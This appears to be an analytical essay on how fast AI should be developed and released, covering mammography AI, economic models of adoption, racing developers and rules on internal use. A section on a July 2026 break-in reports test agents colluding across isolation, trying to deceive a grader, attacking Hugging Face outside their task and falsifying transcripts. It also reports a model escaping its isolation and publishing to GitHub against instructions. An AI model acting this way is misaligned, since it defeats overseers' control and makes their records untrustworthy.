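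The result also doesn't justify every later version of the software. The Swedish researchers used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, and two radiologists read a woman's images only if the program gave them its highest score, 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, on Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, while version 1.7 gave it to 87.1%. The new version may well be better, but installing it changes which women get a second reader, and the trial didn't test that change.

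Other screening programmes cannot count on the same gain as the Swedish study. Cancer detection rose by about 14% in a Korean study and by 4% in another study, where AI replaced one of two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the three results because the studies asked different questions.

Other medical AI has done much worse. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A system for predicting sepsis, already in use in hospitals, scored 0.63 in an independent test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Delaying that system would have done patients little harm.

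It takes time to learn which kind of product one has. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. They could not have come much sooner, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. But a health service could start with a limited release instead of waiting five years or switching everyone at once. The trial was itself a limited release with a comparison group, since half the women had AI-supported screening from the start. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* also gives two examples of AI reading in routine screening, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany.

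Sam Altman applies the argument against delay to AI in general. In October 2026, he argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). That may be true of AI as a whole, but it is little help in judging a particular rollout. People who wait two weeks for a new chatbot already have the old one, so they only go without the improvements for two weeks.

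If development halted, hospitals could go on using the mammography software, but nobody would build the more capable models that might find new cures. That loss would be enormous if Amodei's forecast about curing diseases is right. It is also much harder to estimate than the harm from delaying a finished product, because no one can run a trial of a model that doesn't exist.

### Small steps and stored-up jumps

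The last argument is that frequent releases let society adjust gradually. Schools, companies and courts need to encounter a new technology before they can adapt to it. If developers keep improving their models but release nothing, they build up an overhang, a stock of abilities that the public hasn't encountered. When the release comes, everyone has to adjust to all of them at once. Altman writes that society needs time to contend with "each successive level of AI capability".

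Releasing AI in small, frequent steps causes less total disruption if doubling the size of a step more than doubles the disruption. Suppose AI improves by 12 units a year and the disruption from a release is the square of the improvement. Twelve monthly releases then cause 12 units of disruption, four quarterly releases cause 36, and one yearly release causes 144. If disruption is instead proportional to the improvement, the total is the same however often developers release. The square is an assumption, but something like it is plausible when institutions can absorb small shocks but not large ones.

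By the same arithmetic, slower development reduces disruption. If developers still release a model every quarter but improve them half as fast, each step is half as large, and the year's disruption falls from 36 units to 9. This is partly because there is less improvement to adjust to. But even over two years, when the total improvement reaches the same 12 units, the disruption is 18 units rather than 36. The overhang argument is therefore a reason not to withhold finished models, but it is not a reason to build them faster.

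A halt to development could also create an overhang if companies kept buying chips. If their computing power doubled every year, they would have four times as much after a two-year halt, and could train a much larger model as soon as it ended. An agreement could avoid this sudden jump by restricting chips as well as training, or by requiring developers to increase the size of their models in steps after the halt.

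Small steps also help only if people use the time between them to adapt, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI complained in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), Altman said in August 2026 that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry much sooner. He said people had kept buying from the same companies and working in familiar ways, and he was partly glad because this made the change smoother. If habit slows adoption that much, it softens large steps as well as small ones, and a new model every month or two may arrive long before institutions have adjusted to the last.

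OpenAI once used adaptation as a reason for delay. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues hoped that holding back the larger versions of GPT-2 would give the public time to learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more". Adaptation can support either release or delay, because people need both some experience of a technology and time to respond to it. But a developer that cites adaptation should be able to say who is adapting and how long they need.

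For some abilities, it matters who gets them first. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which people who protect important systems can use frontier AI before powerful attacking abilities become widespread. This is a reason to give defenders early access, but not to release a model to everyone on the same day, since attackers would get it too.

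Altman also wants as many people as possible to have capable AI so that a few companies don't control it, and in September 2026 he responded to calls for pacing by raising the danger of concentrated power, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A company might gain a lot of power over everyone else if it kept its best model to itself for a year, but it would gain very little if it took two weeks to extend access to all its customers.

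### Which kind of slowness each argument opposes

Few of the people who make these arguments want speed regardless of the risk. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop developing or deploying systems it could not make safe enough. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but also proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. The same day, Amodei, who expects as much from AI as they do, called for a "speed limit" on development, Landymore reports.

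| Argument | Against a slower rollout? | Against a lower release cadence? | Against a halt to development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from use | Only if the first group is too small to reveal rare faults | Yes, if development continues and each release changes more | Weakly, since developers could go on studying existing models |
| Fast repair | Yes, for repairs | Yes, if the rule also covers repairs | No, if repairs may continue |
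| Benefits lost by waiting | Yes, but the cost of a few days or weeks is usually small | Yes, for finished improvements that have to wait | Yes, if the benefits need models that don't exist yet |
| Adaptation and overhang | No, a gradual rollout gives people more time | Yes, if development continues at the same speed | Only if computing power builds up and developers can use it all at once |

The arguments for releasing quickly are weakest against slower rollout, such as spreading a finished model's release over two weeks. Apart from delayed repairs, the only serious objection is that users miss benefits while they wait, and they seldom miss much when the release is a new version of a chatbot they already have. The objections to releasing less often are stronger, because they apply whenever developers do so but keep improving their models at the same speed. Only two of the arguments apply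 to a halt alone: the loss of cures that would need better models, and the computing power that would accumulate in the meantime.

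## What pace would be best, and why would competing developers exceed it?

Economists have used formal models to look for the best pace for a risky new technology. In some models, a single imaginary planner who counts everyone's gains and losses chooses the pace, while in others competing companies each choose their own. The results depend on numbers nobody knows, such as the probability of a disaster, so nobody can use them to work out how fast a real company should go. The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions favour going slowly, and why competitors might go faster than any of them would like.

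### A planner who learns by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the deployment of a new technology across many sectors of an economy. Each sector starts with an old technology that produces Q_O a year and can switch to a new one that produces Q_N and improves faster. But the new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster eventually strikes, and every sector using the technology then suffers damage of δ × Q_N a year. The damage grows with Q_N because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. After a disaster, a planner wants to switch every sector back to the old technology, but each sector has a probability η of being unable to switch.

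The planner starts with a probability μ that the technology is harmful. If it is, disaster strikes at a rate of λ a year, so each year without one is mild evidence of safety. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

In slightly simplified form, a sector should switch when its yearly gain exceeds its expected loss:

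Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Here g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. A stuck sector permanently loses the amount in square brackets, which is the old technology's output plus any damage beyond what the new technology still produces.

Sectors where a disaster would do little damage pass this test first. The others follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. If every sector switched on the first day, a disaster would leave half of them stuck, since η is 50% in the example. Gradual adoption sacrifices some output but gives a better idea of whether the technology is safe.

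Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. The planner discounts the future at 4% a year. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, lasting damage that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1 / 0.014, or about 71. If the technology grows at 3.8%, the same initial damage has a present value of 1 / 0.002, or 500. Faster growth also makes the technology more productive, but in the long run the larger damage matters more. By the formula, a sector where the damage would be three times its output should switch after about 35 years at the slower growth rate and about 48 years at the faster one. The whole economy takes about 40 years at the slower rate and almost 60 at the faster one.

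This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner. Many chatbot faults probably fall into this second case, so the result applies mainly to AI that could do more harm than good.

In this model, companies adopt too early because they don't bear all the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a company counts damage of 3 as 1.7, and would switch after about 27 years instead of 35. A tax on use could correct this, but a single tax for all sectors can't change the order in which they switch. If the most dangerous sectors are also the most profitable, a temporary ban in those sectors works better.

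The weakest assumption is that the planner learns at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That may be true of disinformation, but the routing fault in Claude appeared only in live use.

### A planner who learns from use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes that assumption. His planner chooses how many people use AI in each of two periods. If a share x of people use it in the first period and it is harmful, the planner discovers the harm with probability x. After a quiet first period, the probability of harm is:

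new μ = μ × (1 − x) / [μ × (1 − x) + 1 − μ]

Gans reproduces how the planner learns in Acemoglu and Lensman's model by replacing x, which represents AI use, with a constant. The planner then learns just as much even if nobody uses AI, and Gans calls this "lab learning". When x stays in the formula, the planner learns from use and so has a reason to release AI sooner.

Suppose that use of the AI by everyone brings a benefit of 1 per period, but does damage of 4 if the AI is harmful. The planner thinks there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, can withdraw it after the first period, and cares equally about both periods.

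| First period | Expected result, first period | Expected result, second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody uses the AI and nobody tests it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone uses it, which reveals any harm | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Nobody uses it, but laboratory tests reveal any harm | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1% of people use it, which reveals any harm | −0.002 | 0.7 | 0.698 |

Releasing the AI to everyone is worth the expected loss in the first period if the planner can learn only from full use, but waiting is better if laboratory tests are just as informative.

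The small trial in the last row does almost as well as waiting, but it isn't possible in Gans's model, where a trial with 1% of people has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm. This assumption is the model's weakest point, because common faults show up quickly even in a small trial. The model fits rare faults much better. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

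Laboratory tests also miss harms that depend on how people respond. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI might discourage students by making assessment harder but might also give them new ways to learn. Testing the model alone cannot show which effect is larger.

Caution is more attractive when the planner can't withdraw the AI, even when people learn from use. If the chance of harm is 20% and the planner can withdraw the AI, the planner should release it to everyone at once. If the planner can't withdraw it, the best first step is to release it to two-thirds of people, for a total of 0.47 instead of 0.40.

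Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that a tax on harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

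### Limits for a regulator who knows too little

*Technology Speed Limits* accounts for learning both from use and from waiting. The regulator uses the available evidence to work out how quickly the technology should expand, sets that pace as the company's maximum, and revises it as new evidence arrives.

The model assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. If such a company chooses to slow down, it has probably learned something worrying, so the delay is good for society too. The paper proves that this kind of limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company has learned. Among the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

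The model can describe deployment or development, but it includes only one company and leaves out rollbacks, because it assumes that the technology's scale can't be reduced once it has grown. The regulator also has to know enough about the benefits and harms to calculate the limit.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies only development. His regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling of roughly 1%, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the regulator may be unable to keep both promises.

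In his scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Getting below the ceiling means halving the danger 5.8 times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the total would be about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends this to 30. To get below the ceiling in that time, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as he assumes, and in practice somewhat more, because the developer also has to build the model.

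Gan suggests doing the safety research first and then following the original development schedule. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep to the schedule, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for both promises to be kept, this plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

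The 75% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The model also doesn't include competing developers. Its 12-month deadline stands in for them, assuming a rival would need about a year to catch up.

A developer can also do more safety research without slowing down, by taking computing power from its customers instead of from research. Gan found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that this reduces the risk in the same scenario from 75% to 51%. The best plan he tested that could also slow research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more for the same loss of service to customers. The plan that lowers the risk to 8% takes much more service away from customers.

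### Customers who wait for a better model

Faster progress can also slow deployment, even without a regulator. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait. A system installed now is useful immediately but may benefit only partly from later models.

Suppose the current model is worth 10 a year to the company and installing any model costs 12. If the company installs a system now, it gets only a fifth of any improvement in next year's model. A pilot costs 1 and makes the company 10% better at using whatever it installs next year.

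| Choice this year | Two-year profit if next year's model is worth 20 | Two-year profit if it is worth 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install now | 10 | 12 |
| Pilot now, install next year | 9 | 20 |
| Wait, install next year | 8 | 18 |

The company should install now if progress is slower, but run a pilot and then install the better model if progress is faster. This result depends on how hard it is to upgrade. If an installed system could be upgraded to gain all of the improvement, installing now would be best in both cases.

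This model describes deployment by customers, and its main weakness is that it leaves out competition between them. A bank might install an imperfect system today because it fears losing business to another bank. The model also includes only the company's own profit, so the company may not wait long enough to protect other people from faults. Still, customers slow the spread of a fault when they run pilots or pin their products to an older version of an AI model.

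### Developing quickly, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch AI that far surpasses people. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. Even a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would then slightly increase average life expectancy, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

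That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, waiting can be better. In Bostrom's basic model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. Suppose the risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, but 2.5% of people die before the launch, and half of them would have benefited from it. The delay is clearly worthwhile, and further delay remains so until the risk has fallen to about 20%, after roughly nine years.

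The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. A short wait is best if research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves so little.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more about safety once they can study the finished system. So in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If deployment depends on safety tests, the pause is longer for a system that keeps failing them.

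This is the only one of these models in which development and deployment should proceed at different speeds, but its conclusions rest on a narrow set of considerations. It leaves out the loss of all future generations if a launch killed everyone. According to a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom had also planned to analyse this loss but left it for future work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

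Bostrom's basic model also overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. He says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, so a delay would lead to fewer deaths in its first years than the model predicts. His plan also requires the developer to keep the finished system under control during the pause.

### Two competing companies

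A planner with no competitors can choose the best pace. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and more care slows it down. The winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster.

If two teams are equally capable and know it, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they keep cutting back until neither takes any care. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other's capabilities. The model covers development rather than deployment. Its main weakness is that each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to what the others do.

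A simpler example shows what an agreement would have to change. Two companies each choose to go slow or fast, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | Company B goes slow | Company B goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company A goes slow | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A goes fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If developer B goes slow, developer A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going slow. A therefore does better by going fast in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both went slow.

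Now suppose that going fast while the other company goes slow carries a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out the fast company's gains. Its expected payoff then falls from 4 to 2.

| | Company B goes slow | Company B goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company A goes slow | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| Company A goes fast | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B goes slow, A now gets 3 by going slow and only 2 by going fast, so both going slow has become stable. But if B goes fast, A still gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going slow, so both going fast is also stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. The companies may both keep going fast and get 1 each, even though neither would want to break an agreement to slow down.

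The 4 falls below 3 only if the chance of disaster exceeds 25%. Ordinary faults are unlikely to lower it that far, since users bear most of the harm from faults such as bad medical advice. The second table better describes catastrophes that would ruin the developer too. Lawmakers could bring ordinary faults closer to that case by making developers pay for the harm those faults cause.

### What an agreement would have to do

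In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking a promise to go slow, so an agreement has to change the rewards. If every violation were caught and penalized, a penalty of more than 1 for going fast would make going slow the better choice whatever the other company did. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

The companies may also be able to enforce the agreement themselves if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that both start slow, and that if one cheats, both go fast forever after the other finds out. The cheat gets 4 until then and 1 afterwards, instead of a steady 3. If each period counts for β times as much as the one before, and cheating stays hidden for L periods, cheating doesn't pay so long as:

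β^L ≥ 1/3

With β at 0.7, the agreement can hold if cheating stays hidden for three periods, but not for four. A company that expects the race to end soon cares less about later periods, which lowers β, so others have to discover cheating sooner for the agreement to hold.

In the second table, neither company gains by cheating, so the agreement mainly has to give each one confidence that the other will go slow. If A thinks that B will go slow with probability p, it expects 3p from going slow and 1 + p from going fast, so it should go slow if p is more than one half. A public commitment or an inspection might give A enough confidence, even without a penalty.

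In a larger group, it is harder for each company to be confident that the others will hold back. If there are six companies and one moving fast is enough to spoil the agreement, each company needs all five of its rivals to hold back. If the rivals decide independently, each must be at least 87% likely to hold back.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies easier. They don't use a formal model, but the conditions correspond closely to the numbers in these tables. Companies are more likely to cooperate if:

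- they trust one another, which raises p
- they gain more when everyone cooperates, which raises the 3
- they lose less when someone else cheats, which raises the 0
- they gain less by cheating, which lowers the 4
- they all suffer more if cooperation fails, which lowers the 1.

The loss from being cheated matters especially. If the agreement lets a company speed up as soon as a rival does, so that it gets 1 instead of 0, then in the second table going slow is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will go slow too. In the prisoner's dilemma, this clause doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because cheating a slow rival still pays 4, while going slow together pays 3. But it may discourage cheating if the rival can respond quickly enough to shrink the gain.

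### When racing stops being worthwhile

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds the same patterns in a more realistic model, in which two companies can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk of disaster rises when the leading company's AI gets too far ahead of that research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and holding back are stable when it is intermediate, and only holding back is stable when it is high. The last case would occur in the second table if each company got less than 0 when both went fast.

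Both companies are better off holding back if the risk from racing exceeds the extra growth it brings. Suppose their profits would grow 10% a year if both raced and 6% if both kept pace with safety research. Holding back is then better for both if the effective risk of disaster from racing is more than 4% a year. They may still race, however, because each may be tempted to get ahead of the other.

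The companies don't always have to slow down together. In the arrangement the paper studies, a company that has fallen behind races until it catches up, while the leader may pause. An agreement that made a distant follower slow down as much as the leader might therefore be stricter than necessary.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide a new model until it deploys it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a team less careful, because the teams in their model choose only once. Companies that can respond to one another need that knowledge to detect cheating.

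The model assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever the companies do, and that the companies know how dangerous their AI is. Real companies may disagree about which of the three situations they are in. A company that thinks the risk is low would keep racing even if its rival correctly believed the risk was high.

### How much faster competitors might go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far competition could push developers beyond the pace that would be best for them as a group. He considers the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In his scenario, three competing developers get through it in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a rule bound all three, they would take 69 months, with a 6% risk.

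A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. For N competing developers, the minimum reduction is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's chance of commercial leadership, and π is the value of that leadership as a share of everything at stake. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the result is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is only 0.25%, because no developer gains a lead and the rule reflects the danger to everyone. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates but keeps the whole advantage of arriving earlier.

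If one developer slowed to the common pace on its own, its rivals would slow somewhat, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction from a rule that bound everyone. If all three had to put 25% of their computing power into safety research, they would use the rest to develop faster, and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

In the model, developers would also slow to the common pace if they published every discovery immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But real companies would keep some discoveries private, and foreign competitors could use the published ones.

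These figures are much less certain than they look. Gan assumed the speed of the race rather than deriving it from the behaviour of real companies, then chose the value of κ that would produce it. The model therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. The companies in the model also choose one fixed level of research for the whole period, so they can't respond to each other during it.

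The results depend heavily on the assumed risk. If racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the rule could delay development by at most one year, which is probably more realistic than four, it would reduce the 75% risk only to 47%. The common rule maximises the developers' joint profits, so it may not be the best rule for the public.

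The same model gives a rough idea of how long a developer could delay alone without losing much. With three equal competitors, each has a 33% chance of winning the commercial prize. A developer that arrives a year after the other two has a 17% chance, so it has good reason to want them to slow down too. One that arrives two weeks late still has almost 33%. The model covers development, but if a slower rollout hurts a developer no more than an equally long delay in development, taking two weeks to release a finished AI system would barely reduce its chance of winning.

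## Does delaying public release help if the developer already uses the model?

Delaying a model's public release protects people only if the model does no harm in the meantime. By 2026, frontier developers were using some new models for months before the public could. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* gives examples of unreleased models writing security-critical code and analysing safety test results inside these companies. Unreleased models also run experiments and help train their successors.

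METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that developers should not treat a model as safe just because they haven't released it. Staff could misuse the model, or it could misbehave while they use it. Even if nobody uses it, a thief could steal its weights.

Measuring exposure in user-days understates the danger of internal use. If 5,000 employees use a faulty model for 60 days, exposure is 300,000 user-days, compared with 250 million for the hypothetical chatbot that reached 100 million people. To do as much harm, the internal fault would have to be about 830 times as harmful per user-day. That is possible because an employee's agent may be able to change source code or the data that will train the next model, while a chatbot user mostly receives answers. The fault can then reach the public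 later in a different model, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

Internal use is also growing quickly. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund puts Anthropic's own share of all Claude use at about a third, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. These figures come from the fund rather than from Anthropic.

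### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 began in an internal test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, using several models. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test.

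Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Much of this traffic was about deceiving the automatic grader. In their written reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the grader would check how they had reached their answers. By 11 July, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the grading worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the runs ended, and METR doesn't know why they ended when they did.

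Hugging Face announced the intrusion the following week without knowing whose model had carried it out. OpenAI realised its own test was the source only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI made its public statement ten days after the height of the attack.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

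METR's numbers are approximate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR did not try to confirm OpenAI's account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

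Delaying the release would not have prevented the break-in, and a rule requiring more testing before release could have led to more test runs like this one. Isolating tests well therefore matters as much as the time a developer spends on them.

Internal models have also caused trouble during ordinary work. A long-running OpenAI model spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolation and published a result on GitHub against instructions. OpenAI says earlier models had given up on that part of the task because they were less persistent. Persistence is normally an improvement, so a developer comparing the models by how much work they finished would have preferred the new one.

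### How far ahead the internal models are

Anthropic's staff began using a version of its Claude Mythos model on 24 February 2026. Four months later the public still couldn't use it, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written that summer.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. From late February to late September, the best internal model averaged about 5 points ahead of the best public one on a capability index. The chart counts an internal model from the day most employees could use it, so any earlier use by a small team would make the true gap larger. The index doesn't measure danger, and a 5-point lead could matter a great deal or very little.

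Patel expects the gap to grow. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers and consult its lawyers. It also has to train the model for jobs such as designing slides, which are no use to its own researchers. All this work slows its research. If each release threatens more jobs, a company may also keep its best models to itself to avoid a political reaction. Even if the gap stays at four months, public models will be twice as far behind once models improve twice as fast.

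Some employees would deliberately widen the gap between internal use and public release. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* that the story drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. The staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the July break-in supports this.

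*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release can make things worse. The main risk it considers is an AI powerful enough to seize control. The internal model that builds such an AI would largely determine its aims, so by the time of a public release it may be too late to correct them. A long gap between internal use and public release also leaves outsiders less time to understand what AI can do and gives a few people inside the company more power. The post recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows development and internal use, although its author is far from confident about this.

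For more ordinary faults, the value of a delay depends on what the developer does with the model while the public waits. The delay is useful if the developer only tests and repairs the model. If the developer also uses it for research, the public may get a better-tested version of this model but an undetected fault in the next one. A developer that starts training a new model every six weeks will start two or three during a four-month delay.

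### What the proposed waiting periods would block

Several proposals would make developers wait before using a new model themselves. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period before developers may use a frontier model to improve later ones. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) would allow only safety testing for a fixed number of days. Wang also quotes a much stricter rule from the AI Futures Project, which would let developers use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. Patel accepts Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model throughout it.

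| Proposal | What the developer may not do | For how long | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models | 60 to 90 days at first | A qualified agency could extend the period, and embedded evaluators could inspect |
| Anthropic's voluntary version | Use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving future models | 14 days after training | Anthropic, though embedded evaluators could look |
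| Wang | Use the model internally for anything except safety testing | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | An auditor who holds a fingerprint of the model |
| AI Futures Project | Use the model in AI research | Nine months after training | Someone who can see which models the researchers use |
| Patel | Use the model to build its successor | Until it has been public for 90 days | Anyone can see the release, but only an insider can see the research |

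Amodei and Patel would block only work that improves later models. The developer could still use the new model to write product code or manage its computers, which could spread a fault. It could also label work on stronger models as safety research, because software that runs experiments faster helps with both. Wang's rule is harder to evade this way, since an inspector has to recognise only safety testing. But it also stops the developer from using its best model to fix its own security, except that in an emergency the auditor may allow early use of one named version to deal with one incident.

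The word "significantly" in Amodei's clause leaves another gap. Suppose a model counts as significantly more capable if it is 10% better than the one before. A developer could then release five models in a row, each 9% better than the last, for a total improvement of 54%, without having to delay any of them. Wang avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, and would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption.

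Anthropic starts its 14 days when training ends. But developers save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training, and a good one could help with research before training ends. Wang's rule also covers checkpoints. The developer files a hash, a short code calculated from the checkpoint's exact weights, and the waiting period for that checkpoint starts that day. If the developer changes the weights, the hash changes and the new version must wait. This makes cheating harder, but it also delays repairs to a faulty internal model unless the auditor agrees there is an emergency.

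Wang's rule lets the developer keep training while a checkpoint waits. A ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let ideas for better training pile up and then be used all at once when the ban ended.

The nine-month rule would hold research back the most. If a developer finishes a better model every six weeks, its researchers would be using one that is six or seven versions behind, and they would be tempted to cheat by using a newer one. They could also make an old model much more useful by giving it better tools or more computing time. The rule would need to specify whether retraining an old model restarts the nine months.

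Under Patel's rule, a developer might release a model in name only, at a very high price or with tight limits on use. Even if it did neither, the public might be able to use the model far less than the developer does. By Parekh's figures, one 36-hour research run inside a laboratory used 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about ten times what a subscriber paying 200 dollars a month could use in that time.

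None of these waiting periods would clearly have prevented the July break-in, because the agents were taking a test, not building a successor. Wang's proposal comes closest because it sets rules for what the developer does with a model during the wait, which in a case like this matter more than the length of the wait.

### How much time they would buy

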